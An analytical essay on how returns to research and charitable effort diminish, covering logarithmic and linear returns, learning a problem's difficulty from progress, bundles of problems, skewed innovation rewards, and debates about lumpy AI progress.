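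Suppose by-products are worth a fixed amount, c, for each unit of effort, and the main problem is all-or-nothing with full benefit B. The marginal benefit is then:

B/(wR) + c

The main problem contributes less to the marginal benefit as R grows, while by-products contribute a constant amount. By-products contribute more than the main problem once R exceeds B/(wc). If each unit of effort yields by-products worth one ten-thousandth of B, this happens at about 1,090 units in the standard example. From then on, returns look increasingly linear.

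At that point the by-products have contributed only about 11% of B in total, while the expected benefit from the main problem is about 76% of B. Most of a field's expected value so far can therefore come from the chance of a solution, even though the case for the next grant rests mainly on by-products.

By-products matter more if the main problem might have no solution. If the forecaster initially gives it a 50% chance of being solvable, the expected benefit of a solution halves while the by-products are unaffected, so the by-products become the larger part at about 540 units.

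A constant c is more plausible for some by-products than for others. Training the thousandth researcher may take about as much effort as training the tenth. Useful new methods probably get harder to find, and if each doubling of effort yields about the same value in methods, that value adds to the logarithmic term without changing the shape of the curve.

### Progress as evidence of difficulty

These forecasts assume that nobody can see how far the work has got. If the benefit builds up evenly and people can measure it, they can work out D from the measurement. The table shows what researchers would learn from different results after 100 units of effort.

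| Share of the benefit after 100 units | Difficulty this implies | Benefit from each further unit | Units left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 | 0.5% | 100 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 0.1% | 900 |
| 5% | 2,000 | 0.05% | 1,900 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.01% | 9,900 |

Researchers who can see that the first 100 units of work produced 5% of the benefit know that each of the next 1,900 will add 0.05%. A forecaster who knew only that the work was unfinished would expect the next unit to add 0.215%, and later units to add less and less. The logarithmic curve is an average over many possible straight lines, and the researchers now know which one describes their problem, so their returns will be linear until they finish.

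Progress can show how difficult a problem is without producing any benefit. Engineers who have built half a railway, for example, have a good idea of what the rest will cost. Cotton-Barratt allows for this kind of evidence when he says that a forecaster with some idea of the rate of progress should have a narrower range for D than one who knows nothing.

This information can be very valuable, even for an all-or-nothing problem. Suppose a full solution in the standard example is worth 500 units of effort. Planners who see no sign of progress until they succeed should give up after about 111 units, when the expected return on another unit of effort falls below one unit. They have a 51% chance of success, use 66 units on average and have an expected net gain of about 190 units.

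Suppose a very small amount of early work reveals D. The planners can then finish any problem that needs fewer than 500 units and abandon the others immediately. Their chance of success rises to 67%, their average spending falls to 54 units, and their expected profit rises by about 50%, to about 283.

Pindyck (1992), in *Investments of Uncertain Cost*, studies the same effect in commercial projects such as new drugs and nuclear power plants, where a firm learns how hard the work is only by doing it. In one of his examples, the first phase costs $1 and has a 50% chance of finishing the project. Otherwise, the project needs a second phase costing $4. The finished project is worth $2.80. A firm that commits to finishing loses 20 cents on average, because the expected cost is $3. If the firm instead stops when it learns that a second phase is needed, it pays $1 for a 50% chance of $2.80, which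 gives an expected profit of 40 cents.

Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, look at projects whose uncertain benefit becomes clearer with each stage. Some of these, including much research and development, yield no benefit until every stage is complete. In others, such as oil exploration, a firm can skip the remaining stages and accept the risk. A seismic test can save the firm from drilling a dry well, even though it doesn't change how much oil is in the ground.

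Roberts and Weitzman derive a rule for when to continue a project that yields a benefit only on completion, assuming that uncertainty about the benefit shrinks in proportion to the remaining cost. If finishing will cost 100 and the standard deviation of the benefit is also 100, the rule is to continue as long as the expected benefit is above about 30. Most of the value comes from being able to drop the project if the news is bad, so the rule doesn't suit a funder who would keep paying regardless.

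Waiting can also reveal what a project will cost. Pindyck gives another example, in which a project worth $3.20 costs $3 today but will cost either $2 or $4 next period, with equal probability. Starting now earns 20 cents. Waiting earns 60 cents on average, because the firm invests only if the cost falls. Similarly, a research problem can take less work once another field supplies the tools, as work on elliptic curves did for Fermat's last theorem.

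### How early progress can mislead

Researchers usually can't observe u directly, so they estimate how much of the work is done from something they can observe, such as the number of sub-questions they have answered. This estimate can be wrong because, as Cotton-Barratt warns, one sub-question may account for nearly all the difficulty.

Suppose a problem has ten parts. The easiest takes about 1.6 units of effort, and each of the others is about 2.5 times as hard as the one before, so the hardest takes about 6,300. Researchers who start with the easy parts will finish five parts after about 104 units. If they assume they are halfway, they will expect to need another 104 units, but they will need about 10,400. Early progress here is worse than no evidence, because a forecaster with the original log-uniform range would have taken the higher figures seriously.

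Slow progress can also be misleading, because it may come from a poor approach rather than a hard problem, as in Wu's model. If 100 units of effort have produced 5% of the benefit, that implies D = 2,000 only for the current approach. A better approach might produce the remaining 95% with another 300 units.

How credit relates to effort also matters. In *AI Progress Estimate* (2012), the economist Robin Hanson guessed that his area of AI research had covered 5–10% of the distance to human-level ability in the previous twenty years. Colleagues with similar experience roughly agreed. He concluded that, at current rates of progress, human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps many centuries.

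AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applies the same method to two surveys. The answers Hanson collected from about 15 experts imply a median of 372 years from 2020, while a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers implies 36 years. Within the 2016 survey, answers from the eight people with at least twenty years in their subfield imply 142 years, and answers from those with less than ten years imply 24. Evidently, respondents found it hard to estimate even the progress they had seen in their own careers.

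Even if everyone agreed on the figure, they would need to know which credit function it reflects. The computing power available to AI researchers grew roughly a thousandfold in the twenty years Hanson was describing. Suppose the field covered 5% of the distance in that time and that all its inputs grew, and will keep growing, at the same pace. There are two simple ways to project this forward:

- **If credit follows the fraction of the necessary effort**, the field needs twenty times the effort it has made so far. At that rate of growth, this takes about nine years.
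- **If credit follows doublings**, each thousandfold increase covers another 5%, and the remaining 95% takes 380 years. By then, researchers would need about 10⁵⁷ times as much computing power, which is more than all the energy that has ever reached the Earth could run.

The two projections also imply different histories. If credit followed the fraction of effort, about 97% of the progress in those twenty years would have come in the second decade. Hanson and his colleagues hadn't noticed any acceleration, which fits credit for each doubling of effort much better. Cotton-Barratt explains that exponentially growing inputs and logarithmic returns produce steady progress. But 67% of the researchers in the 2016 survey said that progress in their subfield was speeding up, and AI has since advanced much faster than 5% every twenty years.

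## Do returns become more linear when a cause consists of many problems?

Global health includes malaria, tuberculosis, unsafe water and hundreds of smaller problems, and solving one is valuable even if nobody solves the others. A cause like this is an additive bundle, in which each problem has its own difficulty and adds its own benefit, rather than a single problem with one hidden threshold.

Having many problems does little by itself to make a cause's returns more linear, and how much the problems differ in difficulty matters far more. Returns are close to linear if the problems all take about the same amount of work. If the hardest takes thousands of times as much work as the easiest, returns are close to logarithmic after a short linear start.

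The expected benefit of an additive bundle is the sum of the expected benefits of its parts. Suppose a cause consists of 100 problems, each worth 1% of the full benefit B, and each could take anywhere from 1 to 10,000 units of effort to solve, as in the standard example. If every problem gets 10 units, or 1,000 in total, the expected benefit is 25% of B. With 100 units each it is 50%, and with 1,000 units each it is 75%. Each tenfold increase in total effort still adds 25 percentage points, so the curve has the same shape as for a single problem, but reaching the same percentage of B takes 100 times as much total effort.

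At 1,000 units in total, one more unit adds about 0.011% of B, exactly as it would if the whole benefit came from one problem. But by then the bundle has produced only 25% of B, while a single problem would have produced 75%.

This calculation fixes each problem's share of the effort in advance. A team that can move between problems does better, especially early on. In this example, its best plan is to spend up to about 3 units on each problem before trying a new one. Each attempt has a 12% chance of success and uses 2.8 units on average, so each unit produces about 0.042 solutions until the team has tried all 100 problems, which takes about 280 units. Returns are linear up to that point because the team always has an untried problem as promising as the last one. After that, it has to go back to problems it failed to solve with 3 units of work, and returns begin to fall.

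### The law of logarithmic returns

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, claims that returns in areas with many disparate problems tend to vary logarithmically with the resources invested, over a reasonable range. His main example is a research field, but he also has in mind lobbying for a set of related policy changes, or a series of innovations in an industry. He calls this a law only in the sense that Moore's law is one, as a good first approximation.

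The claim applies to realised returns as well as expected ones. Unlike a single all-or-nothing problem, a field contains problems of different difficulties, so its returns curve would be roughly logarithmic even if everyone knew how difficult each one was.

In a companion essay, *Theory behind logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt makes three assumptions:

- Difficulties are spread fairly smoothly over several orders of magnitude.
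- Harder problems aren't systematically worth more or less than easier ones.
- No single problem is worth far more than the next most valuable one, since solving it would make the curve jump.

The table shows why these assumptions lead to logarithmic returns. It describes a small field with forty equally valuable problems, ten at each of four levels of difficulty. Researchers work on the easiest problems first.

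| Difficulty of each problem | Effort to solve all ten | Total effort so far | Problems solved so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 100 | 110 | 20 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1,110 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 11,110 | 40 |

Each level takes ten times as much effort as the one before and yields the same benefit. The last ten problems take 90% of all the effort and provide a quarter of the benefit. Within a level, returns are linear because the problems are identical and each takes the same effort to solve.

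The order of work also matters. In Cotton-Barratt's account, people who know everything about the problems would start with those that offer the most benefit for the effort required. People who know only the difficulties would start with the easiest, and people who know nothing would do something like working on all of them in parallel, with equal effort on each. People in real fields know something in between, so he expects their efficiency to fall between the first and last of these cases.

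### The linear start

The easiest-first case has a simple formula. Let x be the difficulty of the easiest problem, and let k be the number of problems per unit of the natural logarithm of difficulty. Each tenfold increase in difficulty then contains about 2.3k problems, and each doubling contains about 0.69k.

Suppose researchers have solved every problem up to difficulty d. Around that level there are k/d problems per unit of difficulty, and each costs d, so raising the level by one unit always costs about k. Reaching d therefore takes k(d − x) units of effort and solves k ln(d/x) problems. Writing this in terms of total effort gives:

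problems solved by effort R = k ln(1 + R/(kx))

problems solved by one more unit = 1 / (x + R/k)

The second expression is one divided by the difficulty of the next problem. When R reaches kx, the next problem is twice as hard as the first, so marginal returns have halved. Returns are nearly linear when R is well below kx. When R is far above kx, the 1 in the first formula hardly matters, and each doubling of effort solves about 0.69k more problems.

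A field with more problems at each level of difficulty has a longer linear start. In this table, the easiest problem takes one unit.

| Problems in each factor of ten | Effort at which marginal returns have halved | Problems solved by 100 units | Value of the next unit then, compared with the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.3 | 14 | 4% |
| 100 | 43 | 52 | 30% |
| 1,000 | 434 | 90 | 81% |

Spending 100 units on an untouched field gives almost linear returns in the last row and steeply diminishing returns in the first. But the larger field also takes a hundred times as much effort to finish, so adding problems stretches the curve without making it more linear. If difficulties run from 1 to 10,000, the linear start takes about one ten-thousandth of the effort needed to solve everything and yields about 7.5% of the benefit, whatever the number of problems.

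This affects how funders should judge neglectedness. If one field has ten times the spending of another and ten times as many problems at every level of difficulty, the two have the same marginal returns, because both have reached problems of the same difficulty. Comparing only their budgets would make the larger field look ten times as crowded.

### When some problems are worth more than others

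If all the problems have equal benefits, the easiest ones have the best ratio of benefit to cost. If the benefits vary, researchers who start with the best ratios skip some easy problems of little value and work on some hard, valuable ones early. Cotton-Barratt argues that returns are still logarithmic over a central range, because the ratios also span several orders of magnitude.

Suppose a field has 100 problems in every factor of ten, starting at difficulty 1, and at every level of difficulty half are worth one point and half are worth nine. Researchers who start with the problems that have the highest ratio of value to difficulty will have solved the nine-point problems up to difficulty 90 by the time they have solved the one-point problems up to difficulty 10. This takes about 2,130 units of effort and yields 929 points, while researchers who took the easiest problems first would have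 850 points after the same effort.

Raising the total to about 21,700 units adds another 500 points in both cases. Over this range, knowing the benefits adds a constant 80 points, as much as about 45% more effort would. Because the gap is constant, the next unit of effort adds the same amount either way. The two orders differ more at the ends. The best-ratio-first researchers get higher returns at the start, when they do only nine-point problems, and lower returns at the end, when only hard one-point problems are left.

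The slope does change if benefits rise with difficulty. If a problem ten times as hard is worth ten times as much, each order of magnitude of difficulty takes ten times as much effort as the last and yields ten times the benefit, so returns are linear. If it is worth only about three times as much, total benefit grows roughly with the square root of effort, and doubling the effort raises it by about 40%. If harder problems are worth less, returns diminish faster than logarithmically. Cotton-Barratt says the simplest breakthroughs sometimes have the biggest benefits, but not always.

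Benefits are likely to rise with difficulty when harder problems are mostly just bigger ones. Vaccinating a city costs more than vaccinating a village, but it also protects more people. A list of health programmes could therefore span several orders of magnitude in cost and still have nearly linear returns.

*Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* combines costs and benefits by modelling how much money a cause can absorb at each level of cost-effectiveness, without modelling the size of each problem. If funders take the best opportunities first, and the money available at cost-effectiveness q is proportional to a power of q, then marginal returns fall in proportion to 1/R^η as total spending R grows, where η (eta) is a constant. Returns are logarithmic when η is 1 and linear when it is 0.

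The value of η depends on how much more money a cause could absorb if funders halved the cost-effectiveness they required. With logarithmic returns, it could absorb twice as much in total. If it could absorb four times as much, η is 0.5 and total benefit grows with the square root of spending. The more opportunities there are just below the cost-effectiveness funders currently require, the closer returns are to linear.

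According to the same post, Open Philanthropy in 2021 modelled returns for GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, with an η of 0.375. At that value, doubling total spending reduces marginal returns by 23%, compared with 50% under the logarithmic rule. Spending would have to rise more than sixfold to halve them. The figure is one funder's modelling choice, but it suggests that returns to a large collection of health programmes may be much closer to linear than returns to a research field.

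Cotton-Barratt's fields fit the same scheme. He first thought that his model and the post assumed different distributions of difficulty, log-uniform in his case and a power law in the post. In the comments, the post's author pointed out that log-uniform difficulties with equal benefits are the η = 1 case, because doubling the maximum difficulty of the problems solved roughly doubles the total resources needed. Cotton-Barratt agreed. He was still drawn to log-uniform difficulties for important research breakthroughs, but thought a steeper power law might suit opportunities to fund research, because there could be very many ways to pay for mediocre research, especially if a funder advertises that it is willing to.

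The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Selecting the appropriate model for diminishing returns* (2017) applies similar reasoning to individual charities. If a charity takes its best opportunities first and there are no big gaps between one and the next, returns fall smoothly as it grows. Donors, however, often talk about a "funding gap", which can suggest that money is very useful up to some amount and almost useless beyond it.

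### Working on every problem at once

Working on problems in parallel gives somewhat more linear returns than solving the easiest ones first. Cotton-Barratt illustrates this with 100 equally valuable problems, where the easiest takes one unit and each of the others is 1.05 times as hard as the one before. The hardest takes about 125 units. He gives the total difficulty as 2,484 units, but that is the sum for the first 99 problems, and all 100 take about 2,610.

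If researchers divide their effort equally among all 100 open problems, they solve nothing until each problem has received one unit, or 100 units in total. Researchers who took the easiest problems first would have solved 36 with the same effort. Those who divide their effort solve a second problem soon after the first, once each of the 99 remaining problems has received another 0.05 units.

| Total effort | Solved, easiest first | Effort for the next solution | Solved, in parallel | Effort for the next solution |
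|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 49 | 10.9 | 16 | 8.7 |
| 1,000 | 80 | 49.6 | 58 | 33.9 |
| 2,000 | 94 | 98.1 | 81 | 47.1 |

Under the logarithmic rule, doubling total effort from 1,000 to 2,000 units should double the effort needed for the next solution and so halve marginal returns. Easiest-first work comes very close to this, but with parallel work the effort needed rises by a factor of only 1.4. The difference is smaller between 200 and 1,000 units. Marginal returns from parallel work fall to about a quarter of their initial level over that range, compared with a fifth under the rule.

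Parallel returns fall more slowly because the effort is divided among fewer problems as more are solved. At 1,000 units, 42 problems are still open, and each needs another 0.81 units before the next one is solved. At 2,000 units, each open problem needs three times as much extra work, 2.5 units, but only 19 are open.

Cotton-Barratt also tries 200 problems with the same 5% steps, so the hardest takes over 16,000 units. Marginal returns then fall by a factor of 1.9 between 1,000 and 2,000 units, very close to the factor of 2 under the logarithmic rule. The number of open problems falls only from about 164 to 149.

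With 100 problems, the shrinking pool of unsolved problems eventually outweighs the rising difficulty. Marginal returns fall until about 1,900 units have been spent, then rise. The hardest problem takes 125 units, but it is solved only 6 units after the previous one because researchers have already put 119 units into it. This upturn, like the one for a single unsolved problem, occurs because difficulty has a hard limit.

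Researchers who work on the problems in parallel get a straighter curve, but it isn't an advantage to them. They have solved far fewer problems after 200 units, and their later returns hold up partly because they have already done much of the work on the remaining problems. Both groups finish after 2,610 units.

Cotton-Barratt conjectures that people who know the problems' benefits but not their difficulties should work on them in parallel, giving each problem effort in proportion to its benefit. This follows from the Pareto version of his model, at least for problems with equally thick tails (the same α). After z units of effort have failed to solve a problem worth B, the next unit has an expected gain of αB/z. If one problem is worth three times as much as another, their expected gains are equal when the more valuable problem has received three times as much effort.

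### Fields that gain new questions

Cotton-Barratt doubts that the shrinking pool describes real research. He suggests it might fit a project with a fixed list of cases, such as the classification of finite simple groups, a long effort by mathematicians to list all the basic building blocks of finite groups. But he says the number of questions people work on usually rises as a field grows. He therefore thinks that the drift towards linear returns is mostly an artefact of the model and can often be ignored.

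His objection works against the shrinking pool, but new questions can make returns more linear in another way. If solving a problem reveals a new one that is just as easy, researchers never have to move on to harder problems, and returns stay linear as long as this continues. If all the new questions are harder than any the field has faced, the easy ones still run out, and the logarithmic stretch just lasts longer.

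An intermediate case is more realistic. Suppose a field starts with 400 problems, with difficulties spread log-uniformly between 1 and 10,000 units, and each solution raises one new problem drawn from the same distribution. Researchers always work on the easiest available problem. By the time no problems easier than 100 units remain, they have solved 400 problems and discovered 400 new ones, for a total of 800. The 400 they have solved are the half that are easier than 100 units.

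| Total effort | Solved, if the list is fixed | Solved, if each solution raises a new question |
|---|---|---|
| 520 | 111 | 133 |
| 8,600 | 230 | 400 |
| 173,500 | 360 | 1,200 |

With a fixed list of problems, multiplying effort by about 16 and then by about 20 adds similar numbers of solutions. When the list grows, the first increase adds 267 solutions and the second adds 800. Returns still diminish, since total effort grows more than 300-fold and solutions only ninefold, but they diminish more slowly than under the logarithmic rule.

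Whether a field behaves like this depends on whether its new questions include easy ones. A new instrument or method can open up many quick results, but in a field that has exhausted its methods, every answer may lead only to harder questions. So Cotton-Barratt's point that questions multiply doesn't settle whether returns are logarithmic, and the records of actual fields are better evidence.

### Causes with nearly linear returns

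Thomas Kwa (2022), in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, gives the example of a huge pile of trash in a backyard. The best solution is to pay people to haul it away, and each truckload costs about the same and clears about the same amount of space.

Hauling trash, like proofreading a book, has no tail of very hard parts. Cotton-Barratt excludes such work from his law by requiring that the problems be one-off and not too similar.

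Kwa argues that neglectedness is the wrong thing to measure in such cases. If each extra dollar solves the same percentage of the problem however much others have spent, a funder can just multiply that percentage by the value of solving 1% of the problem. The same applies to cash transfers, which *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (finm, 2024) uses as an example.

A commenter on Kwa's post objected that only so many trucks and people fit into a backyard, so hauling has diminishing returns too. Limited space restricts how fast someone can usefully spend money, though, not the total they can usefully spend. With enough time, the crew can repeat the same trip at the same cost. But if the trash has to be gone by tomorrow, crowding could make the last truckloads much more expensive.

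Returns can be nearly linear even if the problems differ in difficulty. If researchers solve equally valuable problems from easiest to hardest, marginal returns fall only as fast as difficulty rises. So if the hardest problem takes at most twice as much effort as the easiest, marginal returns fall by at most half. The table shows how returns become less linear as the range of difficulties widens, assuming difficulties are log-uniformly distributed.

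| Hardest problem compared with the easiest | Problems solved by the first half of the effort | Value of the last unit, compared with the first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times as hard | 58% | 50% |
| 10 times as hard | 74% | 10% |
| 100 times as hard | 85% | 1% |
| 10,000 times as hard | 92% | 0.01% |

If returns were perfectly linear, the first half of the effort would solve half of the problems. These figures are essentially the same whether the cause contains a thousand problems or a million.

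Even when every part costs the same, returns fall to zero once nothing is left to do, and people may not know when that will happen. The Centre for Effective Altruism gives the example of the Against Malaria Foundation, which can carry out only a certain number of new bed net distributions in a year. A donor who doesn't know the limit should expect returns to fall gradually. Money beyond the limit also still has value, because the charity can spend it next year, which leaves other donors free to give elsewhere.

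Suppose a pile of trash could contain anywhere from 100 to 10,000 truckloads, and is as likely to contain 100 to 200 as 200 to 400, and so on for each doubling. The first 100 trips to haul it away are certain to be useful. The chance that the next trip will be useful is 85% after 200 trips and 50% after 1,000. Expected marginal returns therefore halve between 100 and 1,000 trips, whereas under the logarithmic rule they would fall by a factor of ten.

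For a single problem of unknown difficulty, by contrast, returns stayed close to logarithmic even when the benefit built up evenly. The full benefit was fixed in that case, so a harder problem gave less benefit for each unit of effort. By comparison, a larger pile of trash takes more trips to clear, but each trip is worth as much as before.

Logarithmic returns can also look linear to a new funder. Cotton-Barratt suggested in his comments on isoelastic returns that if other altruists have already taken the best opportunities, the best remaining ones will be about equally good. The easiest-first formula gives a similar result. If a field has already received 10,000 units, well past its linear start, another 1,000 reduce marginal returns by only about 9%. A funder adding 1,000 units can therefore treat returns as linear when deciding how much to give, but still needs to know how much others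 have spent to work out what each unit is worth.

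## Do many problems make returns smoother and easier to predict?

A cause made of many problems usually has smoother returns than a single problem, even if their expected returns are the same. In the earlier example of 100 equally valuable problems, 100 units of effort on each gave an expected benefit of 50% of B, the same as 100 units on one all-or-nothing problem worth B. But the single problem yields either nothing or all of B, while 100 independent problems will almost certainly yield between 35% and 65% of B.

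Smoothness and linearity are separate properties. Returns to the 100 problems are smooth, but they stay close to a logarithmic curve rather than a straight line. A single problem can have linear expected returns, like the earlier one whose difficulty was spread evenly on an ordinary scale, and still deliver its benefit in one jump.

### How scatter shrinks

Suppose a bundle has n equally valuable problems, and researchers have a chance p of solving each one with the effort made so far. If the outcomes are independent, the number of solutions has a variance of np(1 − p). Dividing by n² gives the variance of the share solved, and the square root of that is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the outcome typically falls from its average:

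standard deviation of the share solved = √(p(1 − p)/n)

At p = 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.5 for one problem, 0.16 for ten and 0.05 for 100. Halving it takes four times as many problems.

Even with many problems, progress is uneven over small increases in effort. If a funder raises effort on each of the 100 problems from 100 units to 1,000, researchers should solve about 25 more, give or take four. If the funder raises it only to 110 units, they should solve about one more, with a 35% chance of solving none. A year without results can therefore mean very little in such a field.

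### Problems that succeed or fail together

Problems in the same field often share methods and theories, so their outcomes are unlikely to be independent. Let ρ be the correlation between any two outcomes, where 0 means that they are independent and 1 means that researchers solve either all of the problems or none. Each pair of problems now adds to the variance:

variance of the share solved = p(1 − p)[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

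Adding problems shrinks only the second term in the brackets. With p = 0.5 and ρ = 0.2, the standard deviation for 100 problems is about 0.23, compared with 0.05 if they were independent. With a million problems it is still 0.22, about the same as for five independent ones.

A correlation of 0.2 doesn't require a very strong link. Suppose forecasters have misjudged the whole field, so that the problems are either all eight times easier or all eight times harder than they think, with equal probability. At 100 units per problem, this gives a correlation of about 0.2.

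| Effort on each problem | Solved out of 100, if the field is easier | Solved out of 100, if the field is harder |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48 | 2 |
| 100 | 73 | 27 |
| 1,000 | 98 | 52 |

In both cases solutions arrive steadily, but the total is far from the 25, 50 and 75 that forecasters expected. Returns here have no large jumps but are hard to predict. Correlation can also produce jumps. If dozens of problems require the same missing tool, researchers may solve most of them soon after someone invents it.

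### Problems of unequal value

When some problems are worth more than others, the scatter depends on each problem's share of the total value. If the outcomes are independent and p is the same for every problem:

variance of the share of benefit obtained = p(1 − p) × H

H is the sum of the squared shares. Economists call it the Herfindahl index and use it to measure how much a few firms dominate an industry. The textbook *Economic Networks* (2022) notes that H is lowest when all the shares are equal. With n equal shares, H is 1/n, so 1/H can be read as the number of equal problems that would produce the same scatter.

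Suppose one of the 100 problems carries half the value and the other 99 share the rest equally. H is then about 0.25, so the bundle has the same scatter as four equal problems. At p = 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.25, and the outcome will be close to 75% of B if researchers have solved the big problem and 25% if they haven't. A correlation of 0.2 between the problems' outcomes raises the standard deviation to 0.32.

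This is why Cotton-Barratt excluded very heavy-tailed benefits, where one discovery dwarfs the rest, from his law of logarithmic returns. In such cases he suggests using the model for a single problem, or a hybrid of the two. In a hybrid model of this example, half the benefit would follow a smooth logarithmic curve and the other half would arrive in one jump at an unknown point, though expected returns would still be logarithmic.

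The Pareto distribution, used earlier for difficulty, can also describe value. The number of problems worth more than V is then proportional to 1/V^α, and a smaller α means the top few problems hold more of the total value. *A two-Factor Asset Pricing Model and the Fat Tail Distribution* derives H for companies whose sizes follow this distribution. The table applies the same calculation to problems, with p = 0.5.

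| Number of problems | Standard deviation, equal values | α = 1.5 | α = 1 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 points | 7.5 points | 12 points | 32 points |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 1.5 points | 6.6 points | 32 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 points | 0.3 points | 4.5 points | 32 points |

At α = 0.5, the most valuable problem accounts for about 61% of the total value no matter how many problems there are, so adding more barely smooths returns.

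Xavier Gabaix made a similar argument about national economies. If firms were all the same size, their good and bad years would largely cancel out. *Economic Networks* reports an estimated α of 1.059 for firm sizes, and calculates that with this α, shocks to individual firms would account for almost 90% of the economy's volatility.

### How unequal are the rewards of innovation?

Scherer and Harhoff (2000), in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, examined eight data sets on inventions and innovations from companies and universities. The top 10% of cases accounted for 48% to 93% of the total returns. A companion paper by Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies (2000), *Uncertainty and the size distribution of rewards from innovation*, gives the details.

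| Data | Cases | Share of value in the top 10% | α among the most valuable cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| German patents | 772 | 88% | 0.87 |
| US inventions patented in Germany | 222 | 81–85% | 0.43 |
| Patents licensed by Harvard | 118 | 84% | 0.71 |
| Patents licensed by six US universities | 350–466 | 91.5–93% | 0.61–0.65 |
| Start-ups, two samples | 383 and 670 | 62% and 59% | 0.97 and 0.90 |
| Technology companies after going public | 110 | 62% | 0.82 |
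| New drugs, 1970s and early 1980s | 98 and 66 | 55% and 48% | 1.22 and 1.36 |

The 110 technology companies show how much returns can depend on a few cases. An investor who put $1,000 into each of them in the 1980s would have had about $535,000 by the end of 1995, slightly more than the $502,000 from putting the same money into the NASDAQ index. Adobe, Concord Computing and Amgen provided 39% of the $535,000. Without them, the average investment would have done about a third worse than the index. The researchers' first search also missed Microsoft, where $1,000 would have grown to about $130,000, nearly a quarter as much as the 110 investments put together.

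Scherer and Harhoff conclude that substantial variability remains even when a funder supports many projects. Scherer and colleagues found that a lognormal distribution usually fits the data best, and Scherer (1996) had reported much the same in *The Size Distribution of Profits from Innovation*. A lognormal distribution has a thinner extreme tail than a Pareto distribution, so the values of α below 1 are weaker evidence than they seem that adding projects hardly helps at all.

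If project values are lognormal, adding projects eventually smooths the total, but it can take a very large number. If the top 10% of projects account for 48% of the value, as with the 1980s drugs, a large bundle needs about 4.5 times as many projects to be as smooth as one whose projects all have equal value. It needs about 12 times as many if the top 10% account for 62%, and about 420 times as many if they account for 88%.

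Unequal chances of success don't explain this pattern. Scherer and colleagues simulated projects that had the same potential profit but different chances of clearing three technical and commercial hurdles, and the top 10% earned only 24% of the profits. Luck after the work is finished could explain much more of it. In another simulation, 100 companies started at the same value and grew at the same average rate, with random monthly changes as large as those of real technology stocks. After ten years, the top ten companies held 67% of the total value. If real rewards arise this way, nobody could have picked the most valuable projects at the start.

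These figures measure what owners earned, which can differ greatly from the benefit to everyone else. They also depend on what counts as one project. Value was most concentrated among patents, which cover the narrowest inventions, and least concentrated among drugs, which several patents often protect. Even so, the figures make it hard to assume that the problems in a research field have roughly equal value.

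### Does innovation come in large lumps?

Robin Hanson has argued for years with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, about how lumpy AI progress is. One team might leap far ahead of all the others if a single discovery can bring a very large gain, but this is much less likely if progress comes from many small improvements.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, cites DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero as evidence that simple ideas can produce large gains. The program used one neural network where its predecessor had used two. It became superhuman after three days of playing against itself, without learning from human games or from the knowledge of Go that people had accumulated over centuries.

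In a 2018 reply, Hanson argued that one large gain shouldn't change anyone's view of the overall distribution much, just as one large earthquake shouldn't change estimates of how common earthquakes of each size are. Two in a row would be stronger evidence. He said that research on innovation clearly finds most of the value in many small advances. Citations are spread among papers in much the same way in most fields, so he proposed testing whether progress in machine learning is unusually lumpy by checking whether its citations are unusually concentrated, which he didn't expect.

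Hanson acknowledged that citations might reflect how an advance ranks within its field rather than its absolute size, which would weaken this test. *Lumpiness*, a page on a personal wiki, also argues that showing AI is no lumpier than other fields doesn't rule out large jumps, because research in general may be lumpy.

Scherer and Harhoff's figures don't necessarily contradict Hanson, because a concentrated distribution doesn't always produce large jumps. The top 10% of the German patents is still 77 patents. The size of a jump depends on the largest single case's share of the total, which was 15% among the 110 technology companies, or 20% if we include Microsoft. A jump of that size would be obvious within one field but too small to notice in the economy as a whole.

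Hanson makes a similar distinction in *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?* (2022), where he says that individual innovations stand out only at small scales. The exception he describes is at the very largest scale, where increases in the rate of innovation itself came almost entirely from four events: the beginnings of natural selection, human culture, farming and industry.

More recent evidence from AI research points to a few large advances. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to explain why language models came to need far less computing power for the same performance. Two changes account for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. The larger was the switch to the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models, and the other was a better balance between model size and the amount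 of training data. Most of the other changes they tested less than doubled efficiency.

However, the benefits of the Transformer grew gradually. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it made training about 77 times as efficient at 2017 levels of computing power and about 350 times as efficient at 2023 levels. The 2023 figure is an extrapolation from experiments on very small models. If it is roughly right, developers gained most of the benefit of one discovery over several years, as they spent more on computing. Hanson gives another reason benefits can arrive gradually in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), where he says that big ideas usually need many small complementary ones before they work well.

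*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) gives a much smaller example, in which an AI agent tried to improve an image-recognition system. The system's accuracy rose by 27 percentage points, and about four-fifths of that gain came from the first change the agent adopted.

Hanson's view is convincing for the whole economy, where thousands of separate advances average out. It is weaker for a single field, where one or two discoveries can account for much of the value. Small advances can also produce a jump if they are useless until combined. A reader of Hanson's post cited the first nuclear bomb, which needed many small improvements and could not explode until all of them were in place.

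### What smooth returns are good for

Smoothness doesn't by itself make the next unit of effort more valuable. Correlation, for example, changes how much a bundle's returns vary but not their average. A funder who cares only about expected benefit, and who will never change plans, has no reason to prefer smooth returns.

Most funders can change plans, and smooth returns help them do this well. Suppose each project in a programme costs one unit and is worth five if it succeeds. The programme's approach is equally likely to be good or bad, and 30% of projects succeed with a good approach but only 10% with a bad one. Each project then gains half a unit on average if the approach is good and loses half a unit if it is bad, so a funder who commits to 100 projects should expect to break even.

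If the funder instead reviews the programme after 20 projects and continues only if at least four have succeeded, the expected profit is about 15 units. The review leads to the right decision 88% of the time.

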